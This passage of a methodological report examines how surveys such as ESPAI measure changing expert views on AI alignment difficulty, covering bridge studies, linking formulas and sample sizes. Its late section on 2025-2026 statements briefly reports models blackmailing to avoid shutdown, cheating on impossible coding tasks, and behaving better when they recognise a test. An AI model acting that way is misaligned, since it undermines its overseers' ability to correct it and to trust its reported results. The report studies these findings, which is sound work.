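Ho ranks bridge studies as bronze, silver or gold by which data remain usable if the old and new results can't be linked. A bronze study puts a few old questions into the new test. A silver study runs the complete old and new versions in the same round, so the old series gets one more reliable point even if the link fails. A gold study runs both versions in two rounds, which shows whether the gap between them has changed.

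### A bridge that gave the wrong answer

The US unemployment rate comes from the Current Population Survey, which covers about 60,000 households. In January 1994 the government changed the survey's questions and the way interviewers collected the answers. To estimate the effect in advance, the Bureau of Labor Statistics had tried the new methods on a separate sample from July 1992 to December 1993. It compared the two surveys' averages for 1993 and concluded that the redesign would raise the measured unemployment rate by 0.45 percentage points. Anyone who didn't know about the redesign would have taken a rise of that size as a sign of a weakening economy.

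The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1994) published its first estimates of the redesign's effects that February. It later added a note to the article, warning that some of the estimates had proved inaccurate and directing readers to newer ones by Polivka and Miller in *The CPS After the Redesign*.

A parallel survey can mislead because its sample may differ from the main one for reasons unrelated to the questionnaire. Suppose the new questionnaire raises scores by *e*, and the parallel sample would score *u* higher than the main sample on any questionnaire. If the parallel sample gets the new version and the main sample gets the old one, the new version's result is higher by *e* + *u*. If the samples then swap versions, it is higher by *e* − *u*. If these differences are 0.5 and 0.1, the questionnaire's effect is their average, 0.3, and the samples themselves differ by 0.2. Polivka and Miller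 could use both arrangements because the parallel survey continued after the main survey switched questionnaires, with its households answering the old version in this second phase.

ESPAI can avoid this problem by drawing one sample and randomly assigning the people in it to groups. It should also keep the groups similar in size. The parallel survey had only about a fifth as many households as the main one, so under simple random sampling it would contribute about five-sixths of the variance in the estimated gap between them.

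When the government introduced the new questionnaire, it also switched from 1980 to 1990 census population figures. Comparing December 1993 with January 1994 would therefore show the combined effect of several changes. Ho recommends staggering major changes where possible, with a separate bridge for each.

### Converting answers from one item to the other

Subtracting the gap assumes that the two items differ by the same amount at every point on the scale. *Mean-and-spread linking* also allows for answers to one item being more spread out. It matches answers that are the same number of standard deviations from their item's average in the bridge wave:

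$$x_{\text{old}} = \mu_O + \frac{\sigma_O}{\sigma_N}\,(x_{\text{new}} - \mu_N)$$

Here *μ* and *σ* are the averages and standard deviations of the two items. Suppose the new item averages 3.2 with a standard deviation of 1.3, and the old one averages 3.6 with a standard deviation of 1.0. If a later round averages 3.7 on the new item, the formula gives 3.6 + (1.0/1.3) × 0.5, or about 3.98. Adjusting only for the 0.4 difference between the averages would give 4.1.

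*Equipercentile linking* matches answers by rank instead. A new-item answer at the 40th percentile converts to whatever old-item answer is at the 40th percentile. With *F* for the share of people at or below a given answer, the rule is

$$x_{\text{old}} = F_O^{-1}\big(F_N(x_{\text{new}})\big)$$

Five options are a coarse scale for this, so the analyst has to spread each option over an interval. Suppose "as hard as other problems" covers 2.5 to 3.5. In an imagined bridge wave, 35% of people choose this option on the new item and 20% choose a lower one, so the option's midpoint is at percentile 37.5. On the old item, 30% choose it and 13% choose a lower one, as in ESPAI's 2023 results. Percentile 37.5 is then about 82% of the way through the option's interval, so a 3 on the new item converts to 3.32 on the old one.

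Equipercentile linking can handle a gap that is large in the middle of the scale and small at the ends. But it estimates more quantities from the same answers, so it needs more people. It also assumes that people are spread evenly within each option. The analyst should repeat the whole conversion on many random resamples of the bridge data to see how much the final trend varies.

### When the items measure different things

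All these methods produce a conversion between any two items, even unrelated ones. Kolen distinguishes *equating*, which adjusts for small differences between versions that measure the same thing, from linking tests with substantially different content. He considers the second much weaker.

Suppose an old item makes researchers think of superhuman agents and averages 4.2, while a new one makes them think of language models and averages 3.2. Linking the two adds 1.0 to every later result from the new item. If researchers then decide that language models are easier to align than they thought, and the new item falls to 2.7, the linked series will show the old item falling from 4.2 to 3.7, even though opinion about superhuman agents may not have changed.

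ESPAI's separate forecasts for "tasks" and "occupations" provide a real example. In 2022, the even-odds dates were 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations, a gap of 104 years. Adding that gap to the 2023 date for tasks, 2047, would have predicted 2151 for occupations. The actual 2023 date for occupations was 2116, so a prediction based on the year-old gap would have been 35 years too late.

The two sets of questions differ by more than one word. Grace and colleagues point out that people asked about occupations first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and also named a job they expected to be among the last to become automatable. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The 69-year gap in 2023 could come from one or more of these differences.

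The form of the answer also affects the result. In 2023, some people gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others gave the probability for fixed years, which put the same milestone 34 years away. ESPAI assigns these formats at random and weights them equally, so a change in the share of people answering in each format can't create a trend.

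Careful readers misunderstand the questions too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes the occupations forecast as requiring economic deployment, although the question rules out that requirement. Language models drafted most of the publication, and researchers at the think tank RAND revised and checked it.

Rewording also reduced comparability in the 2019 follow-up by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, because only returning respondents got the 2016 definition of high-level machine intelligence. The new and returning respondents' forecasts therefore differ in both who answered and what they were asked. Zhang and colleagues could have measured the effect of the wording directly by giving the 2016 definition to a random half of the new respondents. The ESPAI team used this kind of random split in 2023 when it lengthened its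 definition of AI safety research.

Two items can pass a bridge test and still measure different things. Shepard reports that nearly every NAEP bridge study has found the old and new tests similar enough to continue the trend. She worries that the method may miss differences, partly because the new tests reuse many old questions and partly because a new emphasis may affect scores only after schools have begun to teach it. Similarly, an alignment item that names language models and one that names superhuman systems might get similar ratings in one year and very different ratings three years later.

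It helps to calculate the gap separately for different groups. If the gap is 0.2 among newcomers to the field and 0.8 among people with ten years' experience, the overall gap depends on who answers. No single conversion then works for every round, so it is better to publish two unlinked series.

### Four questions about alignment

A bridge wave for ESPAI could randomly assign each respondent one of four versions of the hardness question. All four would keep the question's five answer options.

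- **Legacy:** Russell's passage and the questions that follow it, exactly as in 2016.
- **Bare word:** "How hard do you think the alignment problem is, compared to other problems in AI?" The survey gives no definition.
- **Current models:** "How hard do you think it is to make today's language models, which developers train further after pretraining, reliably do what people want, compared to other problems in AI?"
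- **Superhuman systems:** "How hard do you think it is to make AI systems that surpass humans at every intellectual task reliably do what people want, compared to other problems in AI?"

The last two versions have the same wording apart from the system they name, so the difference between them has the clearest interpretation.

| Comparison | What the difference tells |
|---|---|
| Superhuman systems − current models | How much the rating depends on the kind of system |
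| Bare word − current models | How far "alignment" by itself suggests something harder than fixing today's models |
| Superhuman systems − bare word | How far "alignment" by itself suggests something easier than controlling superhuman systems |
| Legacy − bare word | How much the passage and the questions before the rating change the answer people would give to the word alone |
| Legacy − superhuman systems | Whether the old item still works like a question about superhuman systems |
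| Legacy − current models | Whether people who read the passage rate a different problem from that of today's chatbots |

Together, the averages for the bare word (*B*), current models (*C*) and superhuman systems (*D*) give a rough estimate of the share of people who take "alignment" to mean work on current models:

$$s = \frac{D - B}{D - C}$$

If the averages are 3.5, 2.8 and 4.2, the share is 0.7/1.4, or 50%. With 474 people per version, the margin of error is about nine percentage points. The estimate assumes that everyone pictures one of the two systems, and that those who picture current models rate them as the average respondent would. Written probes can test both assumptions. If *D* and *C* are close, the estimate is too noisy to use, but then it matters less which system people have in mind.

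Changes in these differences from one round to the next are even more informative. If the legacy average falls towards the current-models average while the other averages don't change, the most likely explanation is that people have started to read Russell's passage with language models in mind. If all four averages rise by the same amount, the cause is probably something that affects every version. Other AI problems may have become easier, people may be using "harder" more freely, or researchers may have become more pessimistic about alignment of every kind.

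Comparisons with the legacy version are the hardest to interpret because it differs from the others in length, its description of the problem, and the questions that come before the rating. A fifth version could put Russell's passage before the superhuman question, though that would require more respondents.

### How many people it takes

The number of people needed for each version depends on the smallest difference worth detecting, *δ*, and the standard deviation of the answers, *σ*:

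$$n = \frac{2\,\sigma^2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\delta^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, so the survey would detect a true difference of that size four times out of five. The published answers to the hardness question have standard deviations between 1.0 and 1.1. With the larger value, detecting a difference of 0.2 points requires 2 × 1.21 × 7.84 / 0.04, or about 474 people per version and 1,896 for all four.

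ESPAI could have tested four versions of the hardness question in 2023. It had 2,778 responses that year, though only 1,274 people answered that question. Splitting those 1,274 people among the four versions would have let the survey detect a difference of about 0.24. The same split of the 738 people who responded in 2022 would have let it detect a difference of about 0.32.

If the organisers want to test all six differences, they can divide the 5% significance level by six to allow for the extra chances of a false positive, which raises the requirement to about 733 people per version. They would need fewer people if they chose one or two comparisons in advance and treated the others as exploratory.

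Detecting a change in the gap between two versions takes even more people, because it involves four averages. Detecting a change of 0.2 would take about 949 people per version in each round. With 474, the smallest detectable change is about 0.28.

### Order and burden

If everyone answered both the current-models and superhuman versions, about 237 people could give as precise a comparison as 948 people split evenly between the versions, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between a person's two answers. But people who have just rated chatbots may choose "much harder" for superhuman systems mainly to show that they noticed the difference. Others may repeat their first answer to seem consistent.

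If the organisers want two answers per person, they can randomise the order and put the second question on a later page. Comparing only the first answers is then equivalent to asking each person one question. Comparing first and second answers to the same version measures the order effect. The legacy series should include only people who saw Russell's passage first.

Evidence from school tests suggests that the size of context effects is hard to predict. *Environment for Embedding*, which discusses placing questions from a national test inside state tests, reports that these effects vary widely, sometimes for unknown reasons. It advises keeping blocks of questions intact, with the same instructions and in the same relative position, and keeping the length and difficulty of the test the same, though even this doesn't guarantee that context has no effect. ESPAI's organisers could follow this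 advice by leaving everything before the hardness question unchanged in all four versions and putting new questions after it.

Four versions needn't make the survey longer. NAEP divides its questions among many booklets and gives each student only two or three of them, and ESPAI already assigns many of its questions at random. Most respondents would have less to read than before, because three of the versions leave out Russell's passage. But organisers would collect fewer importance and value ratings unless they gave the legacy version to a larger group.

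### When to retire an item

NAEP's analysts remove questions from the long-term series if they are too difficult, fit the statistical model poorly or work very differently from before. Kolen warns that removing them can make it hard to separate a change in ability from a change in how a question works. The danger is greater with a single item, since a large shift in the answers might be the change the survey is meant to detect. A surprising result is therefore a reason to investigate the hardness item rather than drop it.

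The organisers should write down their rules before they see the next results. They could agree to retire the legacy item only if:

- probes in two consecutive rounds show that most respondents no longer picture the kind of system Russell describes, or nearly all answers have collected in one option
- the replacement has run alongside it in at least two rounds, with enough people to estimate any change in the gap
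- the published results mark the break, and give both items' raw percentages for the rounds in which they overlap.

The decision also depends on what the survey is for. Shepard notes that NAEP has started new trends because experts had deliberately changed what the test measured, not because a bridge study failed. If ESPAI's organisers decide they care about the alignment of whatever systems developers are building, they should start a new series and say so, even if the old and new items get the same average that year.

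In the meantime, the organisers could keep the old item by continuing to show Russell's passage to only a random group of 474 people in each round, while everyone else answers newer questions. If the passage eventually seems dated, they could use it in every third round before dropping it.

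## How to judge a reported change in alignment difficulty

A better design for future rounds doesn't help readers judge figures already published. If the ESPAI hardness series shows a change, the possible explanations to check are differences in the question's wording, who was sampled, what the question refers to, which problems alignment is compared with, how respondents use the scale and how the answers are summarized.

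### Wording and sample

The wording of the hardness question stayed the same, but the questions around it are harder to check. The 2022 questionnaire that AI Impacts published leaves out the page breaks and survey flow, so it doesn't show which questions people had answered before they reached Russell's passage. Those earlier questions may have affected the ratings, which had risen by that round.

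The sample changed a great deal, but this alone would produce the rise only if new respondents answered very differently from old ones. Suppose people who could have taken part in 2016 made up a fifth of the 2022 respondents, and 33% of them still answered "harder" or "much harder". For the total to reach 57%, 63% of the newcomers would have to answer that way, 30 points more than in the older group.

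Differences by seniority are smaller than this on at least one other question. In 2023, AI Impacts found that 57.8% of all participants gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome from high-level machine intelligence, compared with 48.0% of those with 20 or more years in their field. This makes a change of sample less likely to be the whole cause, but doesn't rule it out, because newcomers may differ from earlier respondents in more than seniority.

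The pattern of who responds looks fairly stable across surveys. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that people who answered the 2019 survey had lower h-indexes (a measure of publications and citations) than those who didn't, and were more likely to work in academia. Less established researchers were also more likely to respond in 2016 and 2023.

### How much a change of referent could explain

Nobody knows what share of respondents pictured each kind of system, but it is possible to calculate how far that share would have to move. Let *D* be the gap in the share answering "much harder" between people who picture superhuman agents and people who picture language models. If neither group changes its mind, the net shift needed to produce a rise of *R* points is

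$$\Delta s = \frac{R}{D}$$

"Much harder" rose by 17 points from 2016 to 2022 if the 2016 figure was 9%, or by 16 if it was 10%. Taking the larger rise gives these results:

| Gap between the readings (*D*) | Net shift towards agents needed | Largest possible share picturing agents in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 85% of respondents | 15% |
| 30 points | 57% | 30% |
| 50 points | 34% | 18% |

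With a gap smaller than 17 points, even a shift by every respondent would be too little.

The last column follows from the 2016 total of 9%. With a gap of 30 points, at least 30% of those picturing agents must have answered "much harder". If they had made up more than 30% of respondents, they alone would have pushed the total above 9%. With a gap of 20 points, the share picturing agents must have risen by 85 points, so it could have started no higher than 15%. The limit on the starting share is highest, at about 35%, with a gap of 26 points.

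So whatever the gap, changed readings can explain the whole rise only if no more than about 35% of respondents pictured superhuman agents in 2016. That is hard to believe, because they had just read a passage about "highly advanced AI". The requirement is weaker if sampling error exaggerated the rise. Based on the estimated sample sizes given below, the true rise could be as small as 11 points, which needs a shift of 35% with a gap of 30 points. For "harder" and "much harder" together, the 24-point rise needs a shift of 80% with a gap of 30 points, or 48% with a gap of 50 points.

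The shift would also have to go in the opposite direction from the one in the literature, where "alignment" moved towards language models. If respondents moved that way too, and language models seem easier to align, the change would have lowered the share answering "much harder". For example, if a net 20% of respondents switched to picturing language models and the gap was 30 points, the 2022 figure would have been 6 points higher with an unchanged mix of readings, and "much harder" would have risen by 23 points instead of 17.

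The fall in "much harder" from 26% to 21% between 2022 and 2023 is much easier to explain this way. With a gap of 30 points, a net shift of 17% of respondents towards language models would be enough, and ChatGPT came out during that period.

The share of respondents who don't think Russell's argument describes a real or important problem fell from 30% in 2016 to 18% in 2022. If none of them answered "harder" or "much harder", the share giving those answers among everyone else rose from 47% (33/70) to 70% (57/82). By Kitagawa's method, the fall in the share of people dismissing the problem would then account for about 7 points of the 24-point rise in the overall share, from 33% to 57%. That is the most it could explain, because any dismissers who did answer "harder" would narrow the gap between them and everyone else.

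### The comparison class and the scale

If other AI problems became easier between 2016 and 2022, respondents would rate alignment as harder by comparison. This is the most serious alternative explanation to a real change of opinion about alignment. AI advanced quickly over those years, and nobody recorded which problems respondents used for comparison.

The 2016 survey's earlier questions may have influenced some answers about AI safety. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, questions on narrow tasks came before those on AI safety, at least roughly. AI Impacts gave each researcher four tasks chosen at random. The possible tasks included playing new levels of the computer game Angry Birds better than the best humans, for which the median answer was an even chance within 4 years, and proving theorems publishable in top mathematics journals, for which the median was 50 years.

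This allows an experiment using existing answers. If people treat the tasks they have just read about as the "other problems in AI", those randomly assigned theorems should rate alignment as less hard than those assigned Angry Birds. The 2022 and 2023 responses are public, and respondents again got four tasks each in 2023, so an analyst could run the test on any round where the tasks came first. A clear difference would show that the comparison class affects the ratings. The absence of one would be less informative, since four tasks may not be enough to change which problems people think of.

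The importance question is another check because most of its options don't mention other problems. The share calling Russell's problem "very important" or "among the most important" rose from 39% in 2016 to 58% in 2022. Other problems in AI becoming easier wouldn't obviously cause that rise. Researchers seem to have taken the argument more seriously, which makes it more plausible that they also came to think the problem was harder, though someone can change their mind about its importance without changing their mind about its difficulty.

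ESPAI has no rating of an unrelated problem whose difficulty stays fixed, so it is difficult to check how people used the scale. But answers did not generally move towards the top of five-option scales. When AI Impacts asked how likely an argument for an intelligence explosion was to be correct, the share choosing the top option, "quite likely", fell from 12% in 2016 to 7% in 2022. People could still have become more willing to use the word "harder" in particular.

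### The summary decides the story

The share of researchers who answered "harder" or "much harder" was 57% in both 2022 and 2023, and the mean on a scale from 1 to 5 went from 3.64 to 3.62. Someone who compared only the "much harder" answers could still report that researchers had become less worried about the difficulty of alignment.

The mean barely moved because both ends of the distribution shrank. Five points moved from "much harder" to "harder", which lowered the mean by 0.05, but two points moved from "much easier" to "easier" and "as hard", which raised it by 0.03.

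Calculating confidence intervals requires the number of people who answered this question, which AI Impacts reports only for 2023. An analyst could count the 2022 answers in the public dataset. The intervals below are calculated on the assumption that about 46% of respondents answered the hardness question in every round, as in 2023. This gives estimates of 338 people in 2022 and 161 in 2016.

| Summary | Change 2016–2022 | Change 2022–2023 |
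|---|---|---|
| "Much harder" | +16 ± 6.6 points | −5 ± 5.2 points |
| "Harder" or "much harder" | +24 ± 9.0 points | 0 ± 5.9 points |
| "Easier" or "much easier" | −12 ± 7.7 points | −1 ± 4.1 points |
| Mean (1 to 5) | +0.54 ± 0.20 | −0.02 ± 0.13 |
| Median answer | From "as hard" to "harder" | No change |

Every summary shows a rise from 2016 to 2022. From 2022 to 2023, only the share answering "much harder" suggests a change, and that change is statistically significant only if the question got about 370 or more answers in 2022. Rounding also matters, because a published fall of 5 points could be anything from 4 to 6.

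These margins account only for chance variation in who answered, not for non-response or changes in meaning. An analyst who picks the most striking of five summaries is also more likely to be misled by chance than the margins suggest.

Another measure uses all five options without choosing a cut-off or assuming that the steps between them are equal. It is the probability that a randomly chosen respondent from the later round gave a higher answer than one from the earlier round, counting a tie as half. This probability is 64% for 2022 against 2016 and 49% for 2023 against 2022, where 50% means no overall difference.

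### Statements from 2025 and 2026

The same checks apply to published opinions about how difficult alignment is. Authors usually explain what they mean at greater length than a survey respondent can.

Jan Leike led the 2018 work on reward modelling and now works at Anthropic. His post *Alignment is not solved* has the subtitle "But it increasingly looks solvable". His evidence is about models released by the end of 2025. In Anthropic's *automated auditing*, an AI agent puts a model in a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to get the model to misbehave. Another model then judges the transcript. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, did better in these audits than Sonnet 4.5 from September, which had done much better than the models from May.

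Earlier that year, Leike had been nervous enough to write an internal memo about misalignment, which he says "didn't age well". This looks like a real change of opinion about one kind of system. The audit scores are comparable only if the scenarios, the auditor and the judge stayed the same. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, though Leike thinks this explains much less of the improvement than real progress does.

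Leike, however, calls aligning superhuman models "the hard problem" and says it remains unsolved because people will no longer be able to understand what the models are doing. His optimism rests on an intermediate goal of building a model as good as humans at alignment research, trusting it to do that research, and letting it work out how to align superintelligence. He drew a similar distinction in 2023, when he considered aligning the next generation of models much easier than aligning a superintelligence, so his increased optimism doesn't seem to come from redefining the problem.

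Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, agrees about current models, calling most of them "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. The "hard" in his title refers to overseeing systems smarter than their overseers, and to ensuring that models behave well for the right reasons in situations nobody can check. He thinks this could be comparable in difficulty to the Apollo programme, a fixed standard, unlike ESPAI's "other problems in AI".

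Hubinger also shows how one person can track an opinion over time. In early 2024 he had given probabilities that each of three specific causes of misalignment would be catastrophic:

- Pretraining alone produces a misaligned model (5–10%).
- Reinforcement learning accidentally selects a misaligned persona (10–15%).
- Training on long tasks in the real world produces agents that seek power (20–25%).

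Nearly two years later he lowered his estimate for the first to 1–5%, but the third still worried him most, and he thought researchers had not yet encountered it in any meaningful way. Because he named the causes in advance, readers can see which part of the problem he came to think less dangerous, which a single rating of "alignment" would not have shown.

Leike and Hubinger therefore agree that current models are in fairly good shape and that nobody has solved the alignment of superhuman ones. They disagree mainly about how much of the difficulty an automated alignment researcher would remove. Leike expects people to be able to check its work because alignment research is their own field. Hubinger calls the plan to use one very good, but thinks aligning it might require solving some of the hard problems. He also thinks there may be too little time to leave everything to it.

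*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could persuade people that a dangerous model is safe even if no AI is trying to sabotage the research. Much of the research consists of judgements that humans make badly, such as how far a test result applies outside the test. Ten reassuring studies may also share one mistaken assumption, and counting them as independent evidence would then make people far too confident in the conclusion. "Harder" in the title refers to the plan that Leike relies on, so this is a direct disagreement.

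Leike reports that "agentic misalignment", such as blackmailing people to avoid being shut down, fell to essentially zero in Anthropic's models from Sonnet 4.5 on. Bowkis and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks. Both can be right because they describe different models and different failures, and for the same reason they don't form a trend.

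Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, sets a much stricter standard of success, a general guarantee that a system will meet a specified target in open-ended use. He accepts that narrow, well-specified problems may be solvable, but cites mathematical results showing that no general procedure can certify alignment for every sufficiently expressive system. He also argues that aligned systems can cause harm together, as when automated applications overwhelm an institution built to handle a few at a time.

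Leike's audit results don't refute this. Passing 3,000 independent tests without a failure would establish, with 95% confidence, only that a model fails less than about once in 1,000 similar cases. Even a model that misbehaved once in a million conversations would do so a thousand times in a billion. Großmann's argument, in turn, doesn't show that Leike is wrong about the models he tested. But they do disagree about whether alignment without a guarantee is good enough to build on, which depends partly on how much risk is acceptable.

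| Statement | System | What would count as success | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike on current models | Production language models | Few failures in audits | Much recent progress |
| Leike on his main goal | Human-level automated researcher | People can trust its alignment research | Increasingly looks solvable |
| Leike on the hard problem | Superintelligence | Aligned though people can't follow its actions | Unsolved, possibly extremely difficult |
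| Hubinger | Systems smarter than their overseers, long-horizon agents | Good behaviour for the right reasons where nobody can check | Hard and unsolved |
| Bowkis and colleagues | Successive AI systems that automate alignment research | A reliable estimate that the next system is safe | Harder than its supporters think |
| Großmann | Any complex AI system in open-ended use, and groups of them | A general guarantee, and no serious harm to society | Not solvable in general, and not sufficient |

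The papers judge different systems by different standards. Someone who coded only the titles and subtitles, putting "solvable", "hard" and "neither solvable" on one scale, might find a wide split or even a trend towards pessimism by November 2026, but most of that apparent change would come from these differences.

Whether a problem seems to be getting harder can also depend on the unit of measurement. In the discussion of *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger argued that the gap between each model and its successor is growing, which would make it harder to use one model to oversee the next. A commenter replied that whether the gap is growing depends on the units. If successive models can complete tasks that take people 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours, the gap grows from 1 hour to 2 to 4, but it is always one doubling. Neither hours nor doublings directly measure how hard the oversight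 is.

### A reporting checklist

Anyone who reports a change in the difficulty of alignment should state:

- the exact question and answer options, and what people read or answered beforehand
- who was eligible, how many answered this particular question, and how recruitment changed
- which system and which failure people had in mind, and whether this comes from their own words or is a guess
- what they compared the difficulty with, such as other AI problems, a past engineering project or a required level of safety
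- any evidence that they used the answer scale in the same way each time
- the full distribution for each round, which summary the analyst chose in advance, and whether others agree with it
- the margin of error on the change, as well as on each figure
- how far the mix of readings would have to move to produce the change, under several assumptions about the gap between them
- which explanations remain, and whether each would push the figures up or down.

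A report on a single author's opinion can omit the items about samples, but it needs an earlier statement by that author about the same system to show a change.

The wording of the conclusion should then match the evidence:

| Strength of claim | Example about the survey | Example about current models | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded result | "The share rating Russell's problem harder or much harder than other AI problems rose from 33% in 2016 to 57% in 2022." | "Opus 4.5 did better than Opus 4 in Anthropic's automated audits." | Accurate figures and a description of how people obtained them |
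| Change in what the result measures | "AI researchers came to see this problem as harder, relative to other AI problems, between 2016 and 2022." | "Anthropic's newer models misbehave less often than its older ones." | Evidence that the samples, readings and scale, or the audits, are comparable |
| Change in the problem itself | "Alignment became harder between 2016 and 2022." | "Alignment became easier in 2025." | A fixed system and standard of success, with evidence beyond opinions or one set of tests |

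The ESPAI figures fully support the first survey sentence. The second is reasonable if "probably" is added, mainly because a change in what the question referred to or in the sample would have to be very large to explain the whole rise. The third doesn't follow from the survey. An accurate sentence for 2022 to 2023 would be "The share answering 'much harder' fell from 26% to 21%, but the overall rating barely changed."
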